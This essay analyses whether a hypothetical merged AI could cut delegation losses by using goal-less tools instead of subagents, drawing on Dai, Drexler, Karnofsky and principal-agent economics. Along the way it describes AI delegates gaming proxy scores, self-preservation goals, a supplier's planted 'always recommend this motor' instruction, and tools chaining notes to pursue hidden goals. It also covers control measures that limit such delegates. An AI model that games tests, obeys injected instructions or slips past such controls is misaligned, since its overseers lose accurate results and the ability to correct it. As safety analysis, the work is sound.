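# Whether a merged AI could avoid agency costs by delegating only to tools

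## Why a merged AI would still have to delegate

A merged AI is a single system that several advanced AIs form by combining and agreeing to pursue one compromise goal. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from people who study how advanced AIs with different goals would deal with each other, and who suspect that merging would often work better than trading. A merged AI would still have a great deal of work to do in many places at once, and it would have to delegate most of that work to parts of itself. Parts with their own goals can drift from the goal of the whole. One remedy is to give each part a bounded job but no goals of its own, and to end its involvement once it returns an answer.

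### How two AIs could become one

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to the SL4 mailing list, started from corporations. Two firms that want to cooperate can trade or they can merge. Trade brings bargaining, contract enforcement, and deals that never happen because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of this but increases agency costs, roughly the losses that owners bear because other people run things for them. Dai thought AIs might find merging much more attractive than firms do. Two AIs could build a third one, design it to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. (A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.) In symbols, with *w* as the weight on the first AI's utility:

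U = w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂

Suppose plan X is worth 10 to the first AI and 2 to the second, while plan Y is worth 7 to each. If the merged AI gives the first AI's values a weight of w = 0.5, it scores X at 6 and Y at 7, so it picks Y. If w = 0.8, X's score rises to 8.4 and the merged AI picks X.

So the weights set the terms of the bargain, and the founders have to agree on them before anything else. They also have to agree on how to combine their prior probabilities, because in Dai's account the new AI uses a blend of the founders' priors as well as their utilities.

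Merging is attractive because each founder has to verify only once, while the new AI is being built, that it will pursue the function they agreed on. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. After that, merging has no "perpetual agency costs".

People disagree about whether any of this would happen. Jonathan Paulson (2023), in *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, pointed out that AIs increasingly look unlikely to have explicit utility functions, in which case merging them makes little more sense than merging two people's. He also compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. This second point is a weaker objection to Dai's design than it seems, because the founders build a new system and need not inspect each other. But they do need to write down their compromise and confirm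 that the new system pursues it, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a neural network. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not. Merging also may not be the only way to get the benefit. Dai suggested in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, would avoid most of the same friction.

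Even if we grant the merger, the saving Dai describes covers only the agency costs between the founders and the AI they build. It doesn't reduce any losses that arise between that AI and the parts that carry out its work.

### Why the centre cannot do everything

Distance alone would probably force even a very capable system to delegate. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and a 3-gigahertz processor runs through some 200 million cycles in that time. A radio signal takes between roughly 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Anything that has to react faster than the signal can travel must decide how to react on the spot. Faster thinking makes this problem worse, because a faster centre can do more thinking while it waits for a signal from a distant part of the system.

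Limited bandwidth is another reason a merged AI would have to delegate. Cameras, instruments and factory controllers can produce far more data than a long-distance link can carry, so something at the far end has to choose what to send, and that choice is itself delegated work. Computing power at the centre is also finite, and any used to route delivery vans is unavailable for the large decisions that only the centre can make.

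Specialised skill is another reason to delegate. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that specialisation is useful even for systems without human limits on memory and communication. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so a system gains little by learning them together or combining them in its daily work. Drexler's best example is a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts began with the same design and specialised during training. Such arrangements can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. Drexler added that if someone did pack everything into one opaque system, the division of labour would reappear inside it but be harder to see.

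The translation example is good evidence that dividing work is useful, but not that the parts need goals, since those experts were pieces of a single network and were trained together. A merged AI would need some component (call this the orchestrator) to divide the work, assign it and combine the results, but the orchestrator could assign the work either to tools or to agents with their own goals.

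### What delegation costs

Economists have a vocabulary for the losses. The party that delegates is the principal, which here means the merged AI. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone else to perform a service and gives that party some authority to make decisions. If both sides maximise their own utility, they wrote, there is good reason to expect that the delegate will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of what follows from this:

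- monitoring costs, which the principal pays, and which include budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as plain observation;
- bonding costs, which the delegate pays to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things, or that it will compensate the principal if it does;
- the residual loss, meaning the value the principal still loses because the delegate's decisions differ from the best ones, even after both have spent sensibly on monitoring and bonding.

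Suppose a merged AI puts a subordinate system in charge of a distant mine, which would yield 100 units of value if every decision there were the one the merged AI would have wanted. The merged AI spends 4 units on inspections, and the subordinate spends 2 on keeping tamper-proof records. The subordinate still favours digging slightly too much, so the mine yields 91 units, a loss of 9. The agency costs are 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 units.

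Jensen and Meckling noted that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, because managers also depend on people they cannot control perfectly. A merged AI with many layers of subordinates would have the same problem, and one good check at its founding would not reduce agency costs in those layers.

Jensen and Meckling were writing about shareholders and managers, but their analysis seems to apply to software too. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two conditions for applying it: the delegates hold information that is hard for the principal to observe, and their goals conflict with the principal's. Earlier research on systems of many AIs mostly assumed that every part shared one objective, which left little for the economics to explain. The paper argues for dropping that assumption on the grounds that language models have begun to show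 goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) extends the idea of residual loss to AI delegates that delegate further, and measures the loss against the delegate's mandate rather than by task success alone. That seems the right measure, since the mine in the example above would count as a success if judged only by how much ore it delivers.

A merged AI would have a large advantage over a shareholder because it could design its subordinates and try to give each of them the right goal. But goal divergence, a difference between what a subordinate pursues and what its principal wants pursued, can arise without disloyalty. The merged AI's compromise goal weighs many things against each other, and a subordinate at a mine may receive only the part about ore. Training may instil a goal slightly different from the one the designer intended. The merger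 can also cause divergence if the AI keeps subordinates that its founders used to run, since some of them may still lean towards one founder's old goal.

### Tasks, goals, tools and agents

The remedy depends on the difference between two kinds of instruction, goals and tasks. A goal states an outcome and leaves the recipient to choose the means, as in "Keep the power grid stable this winter." A task is a bounded piece of work with stated inputs, outputs, resources and end point, as in "From this demand forecast and this list of power stations, return a generating schedule for tomorrow, using at most ten minutes of computing time."

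A merged AI could delegate to subagents or to tools. Economists call any delegate an agent, but in writing about AI the word usually means only a system that chooses its actions for the effects it expects them to have on the world. A subagent is an agent, in this narrower sense, to which the merged AI has delegated a goal. A tool returns an output for an input and does not choose that output for its later effects.

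Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known statement of the contrast in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program is not driven by a utility function, though one could be fitted to its behaviour, as to any behaviour. It therefore has no reason to trick the driver.

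Karnofsky then wrote the difference out as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably produce, and which other actions also score well. An agent's second step is "Execute Action A." Because all the intelligence can be in the first step, Karnofsky thought a tool could be extraordinarily useful and still far safer than an agent.

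A tool might need more data and have to act to get it. Karnofsky's answer appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduced this part of the critique for separate discussion. He says a tool takes its data set as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe, preset ways to look things up, and if more data would help, it reports that and explains why.

Even a tool like Google Maps can have large effects. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, observed that countless drivers follow its directions, that this changes the traffic, and that routes which are best for each driver can make a whole district slower. Google Maps is still a tool because of how it selects routes. In Karnofsky's description, the program picks a route because driving it would be quick, and no step in the program considers what *showing* the route will cause.

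The distinction between a tool and an agent is easy to blur. One commenter under the forum post noticed that "predict" in a tool's instructions could mean predicting what happens if the user carries out the action or predicting what happens if the program outputs it. A system that maximises over the second prediction selects its output for the effects that output will have, which makes it an agent even if it only ever displays text. The display step is therefore not quite enough to make a program a tool, and the definition must also cover how the program calculates what to display.

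Karnofsky had in mind a human reading the tool's output. When a merged AI takes the human's place, its orchestrator reads the output and decides what to do about it. Most of the argument still applies, since it concerns how the tool works internally rather than who uses it. But the system as a whole is no longer a tool. The merged AI has a goal and acts on the world to achieve it, so it is still an agent, and only the tools it delegates to have no goals.

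### A stricter rule than Drexler's

The closest thing to a full design along these lines is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the model that Drexler set out at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that general intelligence could be a growing collection of services rather than one all-purpose agent. Each service would perform tasks for a client within bounds on results, resources and time, and one service would be developing new services. The client may itself be a computer process, so it is easy to imagine a merged AI in that role. CAIS does include agents, though readers often assume it doesn't. Drexler described agents as one class of product that services can supply, listed "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the things they would build, and warned that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe general agents.

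The tool-only restriction, the rule that the merged AI delegates tasks to tools and never goals to agents, is therefore stricter than CAIS. For example, CAIS allows a delivery van to have a driving agent that receives a destination, works out how to get there and stops on arrival. The restriction rules out that agent, however limited its goal. The orchestrator itself would have to pursue the goal of reaching the destination, using one tool to interpret the camera images and another to propose a path.

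This limits how much of Drexler's case a defender of the restriction can borrow. Drexler claimed that CAIS gives up neither efficiency nor generality compared with a single general agent, but the services in that comparison include bounded agents. A defender who excludes those agents needs a new argument for the claim. Drexler also held that a collection of services need not behave like one agent maximising one utility function, whereas a merged AI is such an agent, with the services arranged under it.

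Whether a merged AI would benefit from adopting the stricter rule depends on how much the rule would reduce its agency costs and how much capability and speed the AI would lose. It also depends on whether the rule would last once rivals, or the merged AI's own interests, began to favour delegates with goals.

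## Which delegation costs disappear when the delegate has no goals

Jensen and Meckling divided agency costs by who bears them. To work out what a merged AI would save by using tools, it is more useful to divide the same losses by cause:

- conflict of interest: the delegate wants something that the principal does not want, and acts on it;
- imperfect proxies: a proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, and a delegate that learns from a proxy may deliver the stand-in and miss the real thing;
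- communication and checking: even a loyal, skilled delegate has to find out what the job is, and the principal has to find out whether the result is any good.

Taking away a delegate's goals removes the conflict of interest. It does much less to solve the problems with proxies, and it probably makes communication and checking more work, because someone has to spell out every task.

Recent writing on AI often discusses delegation losses that arise without any conflict of interest. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat delegation to an AI as a principal-agent problem "without divergent interests". They attribute the losses to gaps in the specification, in the principal's information and in the principal's ability to observe the delegate. The assumption that interests don't diverge fits a tool well, but it seems too generous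 for AI agents that have picked up goals of their own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* similarly splits the loss into parts for mandate, information and coordination.

### Pay and secrecy

A conflict of interest costs the principal money even when nobody misbehaves, because the principal has to pay for good conduct. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* gives the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. A good outcome is worth 2,000 and a bad one 500. The chance of a good outcome is two thirds if the miner works hard and one third if the miner slacks.

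Suppose hard work costs the miner the equivalent of 100, and the owner can pay a bonus for the good outcome but can't impose a fine for the bad one. Hard work raises the miner's chance of the bonus from 1/3 to 2/3, so the bonus has to be at least 300 to make hard work worthwhile. The owner then pays 300 × 2/3 = 200 on average for work that cost the miner 100. Economists call the extra 100 an agency rent. The mine yields 1,500 on average with hard work, so the owner keeps 1,300. If a tool did the same work using 100 worth of electricity and computing, the owner would keep 1,400.

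The general version comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A delegate divides effort *t* among several activities. The principal receives a benefit B(t), and the delegate bears a personal cost C(t). The principal sees only a noisy measurement of performance, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit measured. With one measurement, the two parties' joint surplus is

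B(t) − C(t) − ½ · r · α² · σ²

where *r* is how strongly the delegate dislikes risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The last term is a pure loss, since performance pay makes the delegate's income depend partly on luck. The conflict of interest comes from how the delegate chooses *t*. It maximises its expected pay minus C(t), and B(t) plays no part in the choice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if both parties have the same objective, the principal should set α to zero and gets the best possible result. They also allow for workers who don't mind working up to a certain point. Below that point, such workers don't care how they divide their time, so they will do it however the principal prefers. A tool has no preferences about anything. Incentive pay would have no effect on it, so the merged AI can drop the pay, the rent and the loss from risk.

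A tool also has no motive to hide information. A tool that estimates ore reserves may have data the orchestrator never sees, but it won't skew the estimate to get a bigger computing budget. It can still be wrong or leave out something important that no one asked for.

A delegate with no goals is also easier to check. If a tool produces 10,000 estimates, the orchestrator can check a random 100 of them and get a fair idea of the error rate in the rest. It would learn much less from the same sample if the delegate were an agent that can tell when someone is checking.

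All of this assumes that the merged AI owns its tools. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a market in which AI delegates belong to other parties. The seller chooses which model to run and how much computing to use, the buyer sees only the output, and billing by computing effort gives the seller reasons to depart from what the buyer wants. A merged AI that rents its tools therefore still has to manage a conflict of interest with their owner, who could substitute a cheaper model, even though the tools themselves may have no goals.

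### Why tools still do too much of what is measured

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result, a homeowner hires a home-improvement contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worth nothing without some of these. The best contract is then a flat wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

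Suppose, for example, that the contractor will willingly work ten hours, and the job is worth 10 × √(hours spent on care × hours spent on speed). An even split makes it worth 50. On a flat wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the homeowner's instructions. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts all ten hours into speed, and the job is worth zero.

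Training affects a tool much as a speed bonus affects a contractor, even though the tool has no goals. A developer tries many versions of a system and keeps the ones that score best. If the score counts only speed, and care uses capacity that could have gone into speed, the developer discards the careful versions.

A flat wage works for a contractor because he already knows how to fit a kitchen and has some idea of what homeowners like. It doesn't work for a tool that gets its skill by training on a score, because the tool wouldn't learn the skill without the score. The merged AI could instead take a broadly trained model and explain the job to it, which is closer to paying a flat wage. But someone had to use some measure to train that model to follow explanations.

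*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, gives a reason to expect worse results from AI than from contractors. Written requirements always leave things out, and AI agents search for the omissions systematically and iterate orders of magnitude faster than people do. This search doesn't require a goal in the world. Trying many programs and keeping those that pass the tests is enough to find one that passes for the wrong reason. A merged AI would write better tests than a human manager, but it would also search harder for programs that pass them, and it's unclear which effect would be larger.

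So what does a merged AI gain on proxies by using tools? Mostly, it avoids a delegate that cares about the proxy for its own sake. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models such a delegate. An AI agent has a fixed amount of computing capacity and values both the firm's profit and a proxy score, such as apparent success on a test. It moves capacity *b* from useful work to the score until one more unit would lose as much expected profit as it gains in score:

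expected profit lost per unit = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here ψ sets how much the agent values the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the returns to chasing it fall off. With made-up values of ψ = 60 and b₀ = 10, and useful work worth a constant 2 per unit, the agent diverts 20 units of capacity to chasing the score. Pinter assumes that this agent has the information to weigh useful production against the score, and that the owner knows the agent's objective but can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

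A tool doesn't make this trade. Its errors come from its training, and the merged AI can look for them, retrain the tool, or stop using it without resistance. A delegate like Pinter's has a conflict of interest that grew out of the imperfect proxy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer another remedy that suits tools fairly well. They found that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A merged AI could divide tasks much more finely than a firm can, because a tool doesn't need enough work to fill a day. One tool could calculate pump pressures, which the orchestrator can test against real pumps, and the developer could train that tool as hard as possible. The orchestrator would have to spend its own time judging whether the pumps suit the mine, which is harder to score.

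### The exchange between Dai and Shah

The most direct discussion of these costs took place in June 2019, in the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual job. Dai argued that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, and that loyal copies would remove nearly all of that cost. This includes the cost of auditing, costly signalling, and trades that fail because one side knows more than the other.

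In a draft summary for a newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but had two reservations. The first was that aligned AIs would still have different information. The second was that the argument didn't seem to hold for something like CAIS, where each service is optimised for its own task, because the services would probably have principal-agent problems with each other.

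Dai replied that economists use "asymmetric information" to mean that two parties with different values often can't just ask each other for the truth. In Dai's example, a monopolist would like to charge each buyer slightly less than the product is worth to that buyer, but can't ask what it is worth because every buyer would name a low figure. Say the product costs 3 to make, and is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to another. The monopolist earns about 7 by charging just under 10 and selling one, or about 6 by charging just under 6 and selling two. So the monopolist charges nearly 10, and the second buyer doesn't buy, although that sale would have created 3 units of value. Copies of one AI have the same values, so they could ask each other and get honest answers. They would still face the technical cost of moving information, but Dai thought this would be much smaller.

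On CAIS, Dai agreed with Shah, and took the point as a reason to expect competition to favour unified agents over services.

Shah wasn't convinced that the technical cost was small. In Shah's experience, the problem at large companies was that the plan, to the extent that there was one, was too large and complex to understand easily, not that people disagreed with the company's aims. Explaining the full plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly aligned workers would do better with only a partial view of it.

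Dai answered that they wouldn't need the full plan. The economist Robin Hanson had described a firm whose divisions run like separate companies, while a chief executive looks for the rare cases in which coordinating them is worthwhile. Shah objected that such divisions no longer compete with outside firms, so the company loses one way to tell which divisions are good, though Shah guessed that this effect was small. Dai pointed out that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. Shah had been picturing each division as a monopoly in its area, with nothing to replace it if it was bad, but wasn't sure that this would be so.

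Dai also linked to a list by Hanson of ways firms are inefficient, most of which seemed to come from differences in values. This persuaded Shah, who said that principal-agent issues now looked "significantly larger than other issues". Dai then said some doubt remained, because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai hadn't been able to find out what else caused poor coordination, and Hanson hadn't answered when asked.

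Both sides relied mostly on impressions of human companies, so Shah's concession shouldn't count for much. But the exchange helps show what delegating only to tools would change. Shah's worry about CAIS combines two of the costs. Services that are agents could have a real conflict of interest. If the services are tools, one might plan for the fastest deliveries and another for the lowest fuel use, and their plans might clash, but neither would deliberately misreport its figures. The orchestrator would have a proxy problem but no principal-agent problem in Dai's sense.

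Restricting delegation to tools also rules out Dai's way of avoiding the communication cost. A division can run without the full plan because it has a goal and works out the details itself. Tools have no goals, so the orchestrator has to hold the plan and break it into tasks.

*What fully automated firms will look like* optimistically describes AI firms that spread ideas across the whole organisation instantly and preserve all the tacit knowledge of millions of copies. But the centre would still have to read it all, and if a million copies each wrote 1,000 words an hour, that would be a billion words an hour. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* grants that a principal that is itself a language model can keep reading for longer than a human could. But it can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to lose information in long texts. A principal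 that followed every step of every delegate's work would also have little reason to delegate.

Specifying tasks for AI takes some extra work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that AI systems tend to interpret tasks in ways no human employee would, especially when the instructions leave an assumption unstated. An employee told to cut the fuel bill knows not to cancel the deliveries. A merged AI might predict such misreadings more easily than a human would, particularly if it trained the tool itself, but it would still have to write down the missing assumptions.

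### Loyal copies instead of tools

Dai's loyal copies and the tool-only restriction both remove the same conflict of interest, because the copies share the merged AI's goals and tools have no goals. In *Superintelligence*, which a later commenter quoted under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Nick Bostrom wrote that the modules of an AI, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that diverge from the whole system's, and that such an AI would gain from having "perfectly loyal parts". That description fits both modules that share the system's preferences and modules that have none.

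Loyal copies would be better delegates than tools, so restricting a merged AI to tools is worthwhile only if it can't keep its copies loyal. A loyal copy told to run a mine would already know how much the merged AI cares about the river beside it. Nobody would have to invent a score for river damage or write a rule for every kind of spill. Loyal copies would therefore reduce the need for proxies and communication as well as avoiding conflicts of interest, while tools only avoid conflicts of interest.

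A merger requires the founders to verify that their new system pursues the compromise goal. If they can do this, an exact copy of the system will pursue that goal too, at least on the day it starts work. The same ability therefore makes loyal copies possible, which makes it harder to defend delegating only to tools.

One way loyalty could still fail is that identical values don't guarantee a shared aim. If each copy cares about *its own* survival, two copies will fight over the last computer even though they have the same values. A commenter under Hanson's post *Shulman On Superorgs* made a similar point, that minds which all hold the individual paramount won't form much of a collective. The founders would have to give the merged AI a goal about outcomes in the world that doesn't favor whichever copy is thinking.

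The values of copies may also drift. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software copies of human brains that would readily sacrifice themselves for their group. In response, Hanson read Shulman as treating values like a small, fixed file that every part of a large system can easily share. He doubted that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts adapt separately to local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of effort. Hanson added that both species and human organisations share values well on small scales and much less well on large ones.

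*Shulman On Superorgs* quotes Shulman's proposals for keeping copies loyal: testing them exhaustively, putting them in staged situations, inspecting their software, and replacing each one after a short time with a fresh copy from the same saved state. Regular replacement should counter slow drift, but it also discards whatever the copy learned on the job, and Hanson expected innovation to suffer. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each particular job than a specialist. Dai thought this trade-off would be harsher for copied human minds than for AI, since an AI copy could probably specialise and keep its values.

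Hanson's evidence comes from evolved creatures and human institutions, which nobody designed to share a goal, so it may be weak evidence about a system built to check its own parts. It is more persuasive on specialisation. A merged AI won't want to run a complete copy of itself in every van and pump, so many of its delegates would be smaller, separately trained systems, and the proof that covered the original would not cover them. The tool-only restriction is most useful for these delegates.

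### How large the losses would have to be

Hanson thinks agency losses are usually modest. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI would pursue easily measured goals until people lost control of where society was going. Hanson answered that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational delegates, who could hardly be smarter, and still find limited losses. For example, a twelve-year-old monarch would not obviously be worse off with smarter ministers. He also thought it plausible that if a principal does twice as much through delegates, the value and the losses both roughly double, so the share lost stays about the same.

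This is decent evidence about delegates that shirk or pad their bills, but weaker evidence about delegates that do something nobody thought of. Most of these models assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take and that contracts hold, so they can't show how much harm an unforeseen action would do. A merged AI has an advantage over the young monarch because it would probably be more capable than its delegates. Hanson lists uniqueness and the ability to coordinate with each other among the traits that make delegates harder to manage. A merged AI could replace a subagent easily, but subagents built from the same model might coordinate very well.

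Hardly anyone has measured what share of capacity is lost to AI delegates. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values for the model of diverted capacity, and their central answers implied relatively little diversion. These answers are guesses from the kind of system whose loyalty is in question.

An illustrative example shows what the merged AI would need to know. A project is worth 1,000 and has 200 steps. Specifying and checking each step for a tool costs 1.5, so tools cost 300 in all. A subagent costs 50 to monitor and loses 10% of the project's value through goal divergence, so it costs 50 + 100 = 150. Assume that both would do the work equally well and equally fast. The subagent is cheaper by 150. If *d* is the share of value lost to divergence, tools win only when

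50 + 1,000 · d > 300, so d > 25%

The threshold depends heavily on the cost per step. If that cost falls from 1.5 to 0.75, tools cost 150 in total and break even with the subagent at a loss of 10%. A merged AI that is very good at writing and checking specifications might manage that, although the same skill should also make subagents cheaper to monitor. Relying on proxies can raise the threshold. If the checks miss errors that cost 5% of the project's value, and the subagent makes no such errors, the threshold rises from 25% to 30%. Tools are unlikely to beat a loyal copy. A copy that costs 50 to monitor and loses only 1% costs 60 in all, so tools would beat it only if each step cost less than 0.30.

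These figures leave out rare disasters, which are probably the best reason to prefer tools. Suppose the subagent normally loses 10% as before, but has a small chance *p* of also doing 100,000 worth of damage outside the project, perhaps by taking over machinery that it needs for its goal. Its expected cost is 150 + 100,000 · p, which exceeds 300 once *p* is above 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. Tools can cause disasters too, if the orchestrator acts on a bad answer, so *p* should count only the extra chance of disaster from using the subagent. Even so, a merged AI that is confident about the ordinary 10% might have trouble showing that this extra chance is below 1 in 670.

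## How a task is handed to a tool

In the example of the 200-step project, the only overhead of using tools was specifying and checking each step. For each step, the orchestrator picks a piece of work, writes the terms, calls a tool, checks what comes back, decides what to keep, and chooses the next call. At any of these points, a small change can give the tool a goal instead of a task, perhaps without anyone intending it.

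Engineering design looks like work for an agent, because a useful design system has to discuss what the client wants, model the physical world, search for plans and explain them. Drexler split this work into layers. A conversational layer turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description, and a second layer turns that into a formal specification. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again. Good designs go into a shared library. No component has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world.

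If the client is a merged AI, the conversational layer is mostly unnecessary, since the orchestrator can write in whatever format the tools accept. The second layer is still needed and probably gets harder, because somebody has to turn a compromise goal that covers everything into a few numbers for one machine.

### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a merged AI runs a mine that is filling with water. "Keep the mine dry" is a goal, because the recipient has to choose between pumping, sealing the rock and digging somewhere else, whereas "Design a pump to this specification" is a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat this as a matter of granularity, in that a coarse request may leave the recipient to break the job down further. The AI could have a tool break a job into ten subtasks and return the list. But if the tool could also send those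 subtasks to other tools, it would be running the project.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that some work is much easier to verify than other work. A delegator can assign a mathematical proof to a recipient it doesn't trust, because it can check the proof. Open-ended research needs either a trusted recipient or extensive supervision. An orchestrator that uses only tools should therefore divide a project at points where it can check the result, even if an engineer would divide it elsewhere.

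Next come the terms. For the pump, they might be:

- inputs: the depth of the shaft, the chemistry of the water, a list of available motors and some earlier designs;
- output: dimensions, parts and predicted performance for up to five pumps, in a fixed format;
- requirements: lift 200 litres a second by 80 metres, using at most 220 kilowatts;
- resources: 500 processor-hours and one simulator, with no network access;
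- end point: stop after two hours, or sooner if five designs pass the simulation.

*Agent Contracts* (2026), which formally defines terms like these, separates the input from the resources the recipient may use, because a short question can require a lot of computing. It also separates the criteria for success from the conditions that end the contract, which apply whether or not the work has succeeded. This second separation is important for keeping the work a task. A two-hour limit runs out by itself, but the condition "stop when the mine is dry" may never be met, and a system working under it would benefit from more time, computing power and control over the mine. Permission to acquire resources would make this worse, because the system could then act on those incentives.

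In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his recent essays, Drexler writes that for bounded tasks "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption." This is true only if the task's terms penalize resource use. If there is no penalty for using processor-hours below the 500-hour limit, nothing discourages the tool from using all of them.

The terms should also allow the tool to fail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) accepts a qualified refusal to answer, or a referral back to the delegator, as well as a valid answer. Without that option, a tool that can't meet the 220-kilowatt limit has to return something that appears to meet it. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) described an earlier version of the design system in which one component flags requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible. A merged AI may need its tools to have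 the option to refuse or question a task more than a human client does. Tomašev and colleagues note that experienced people sometimes give incomplete instructions because they misjudge what junior colleagues know, and the gap in knowledge between a merged AI and a small design tool could be far wider.

The call should give the tool only what the terms list. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends that contracts separate channels that may shape a system's goals from channels that only supply data. The motor list is data. If a supplier has added the sentence "always recommend this motor" and the tool complies, the supplier has given the tool an instruction that the orchestrator never wrote. The paper also recommends that contracts distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. The orchestrator can throw away a drawing, but it may not be able to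 cancel an order for 40 tonnes of steel, so it should place such orders itself.

The next step is to check the tool's output. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* combines ordinary code, which can test whether the format is right and the numbers add up, with graded judgements by a model. The result is pass, fail or indeterminate. Some checks take very little work. Lifting 200 litres of water by 80 metres every second takes at least 157 kilowatts, so a design with a stated power use of 140 kilowatts is wrong, and the orchestrator can reject it without knowing how the tool works. Whether a crew could repair the pump underground is harder to settle. If that check is indeterminate, the orchestrator has reason to spend more, perhaps on a second opinion or a prototype.

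The result that the orchestrator uses to judge the tool also matters. Suppose it waits a year, measures how much ore the mine has produced, and keeps whichever design tool had the best record. This favours tools whose outputs lead to more ore by any route, whether that is a better pump or an alarming safety note that gets the orchestrator to spend more on maintenance. A tool kept because of the note is being selected for the effects of its message, which is how a tool starts to become an agent. Drexler's architecture uses experience from finished products to improve later designs, so it can't ignore distant results altogether. It seems safer to use them to correct the simulator than to score the tools directly. If the bearings wear out 20% sooner than predicted, the orchestrator can change the wear model and keep scoring new designs in simulation.

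The orchestrator then has to decide what to keep. Drexler's default is to start every call from the same saved state, so that each answer is a single decision with no history. A tool with no memory can't help another tool now in exchange for help later. But discarding everything would waste good work, so the 2015 design includes a curator, which stores new designs that perform well in a standard form. The system therefore accumulates knowledge although the individual tools don't, which Drexler describes in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) as continuity of knowledge without continuity of "self". The standard form matters because if tools could store free-text notes, one call could leave instructions for the next, and a chain of two-hour calls could pursue a goal for months.

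Finally, the orchestrator chooses the next call. It might ask for a cheaper pump, run another simulation, or give up on pumps and seal the rock. A tool can recommend one of these, but if the orchestrator always follows the recommendation, the tool is choosing its own next task, and the work as a whole has no end point even though every part does. Ordinary AI agents work much like this. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* describes a run of such an agent as a series of proposed tool calls and observations that leads to a final response. Under the tool-only restriction, the individual calls could look the same, but the orchestrator would decide what comes next.

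### Limits from outside the tool

The internal workings of modern AI systems are hard to understand, so Drexler looked for limits that would work anyway. These limits apply to the information a tool receives, the state it retains, the size of the model and the focus of its training.

Drexler calls limiting the information a system receives "knowledge metering". One of his examples is a system that has superhuman skill at designing hypersonic aircraft, including their structure, heating and aerodynamics, but has never received any information about language, politics or geophysics. Some facts can't be worked out from first principles. For example, however clever a system is, it can't deduce Chinese vocabulary without seeing some Chinese.

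The limit on size uses one AI to rewrite another:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

If the metric rewards better performance on a set of tasks, the new AI is more capable. Drexler proposes rewarding the shortest description of a system that still passes the tests, a process he calls distillation. Storing a plan for acting in the outside world takes information, so compression should tend to remove the plan if the tests don't require it. A system might still hide a plan inside a part it needs. Drexler answers that the process could replace that part with a new, simpler one that does the same job, without anyone having to understand the old part.

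Retained state is the simplest to control, since restarting a tool from a saved copy, or checkpoint, erases whatever the last call added. Training focus works more gradually, as a developer trains each tool on a narrow curriculum and then optimises it hard for its own task. Anything else the tool does uses capacity and lowers its score, so in Drexler's view strong optimisation makes the tool narrower.

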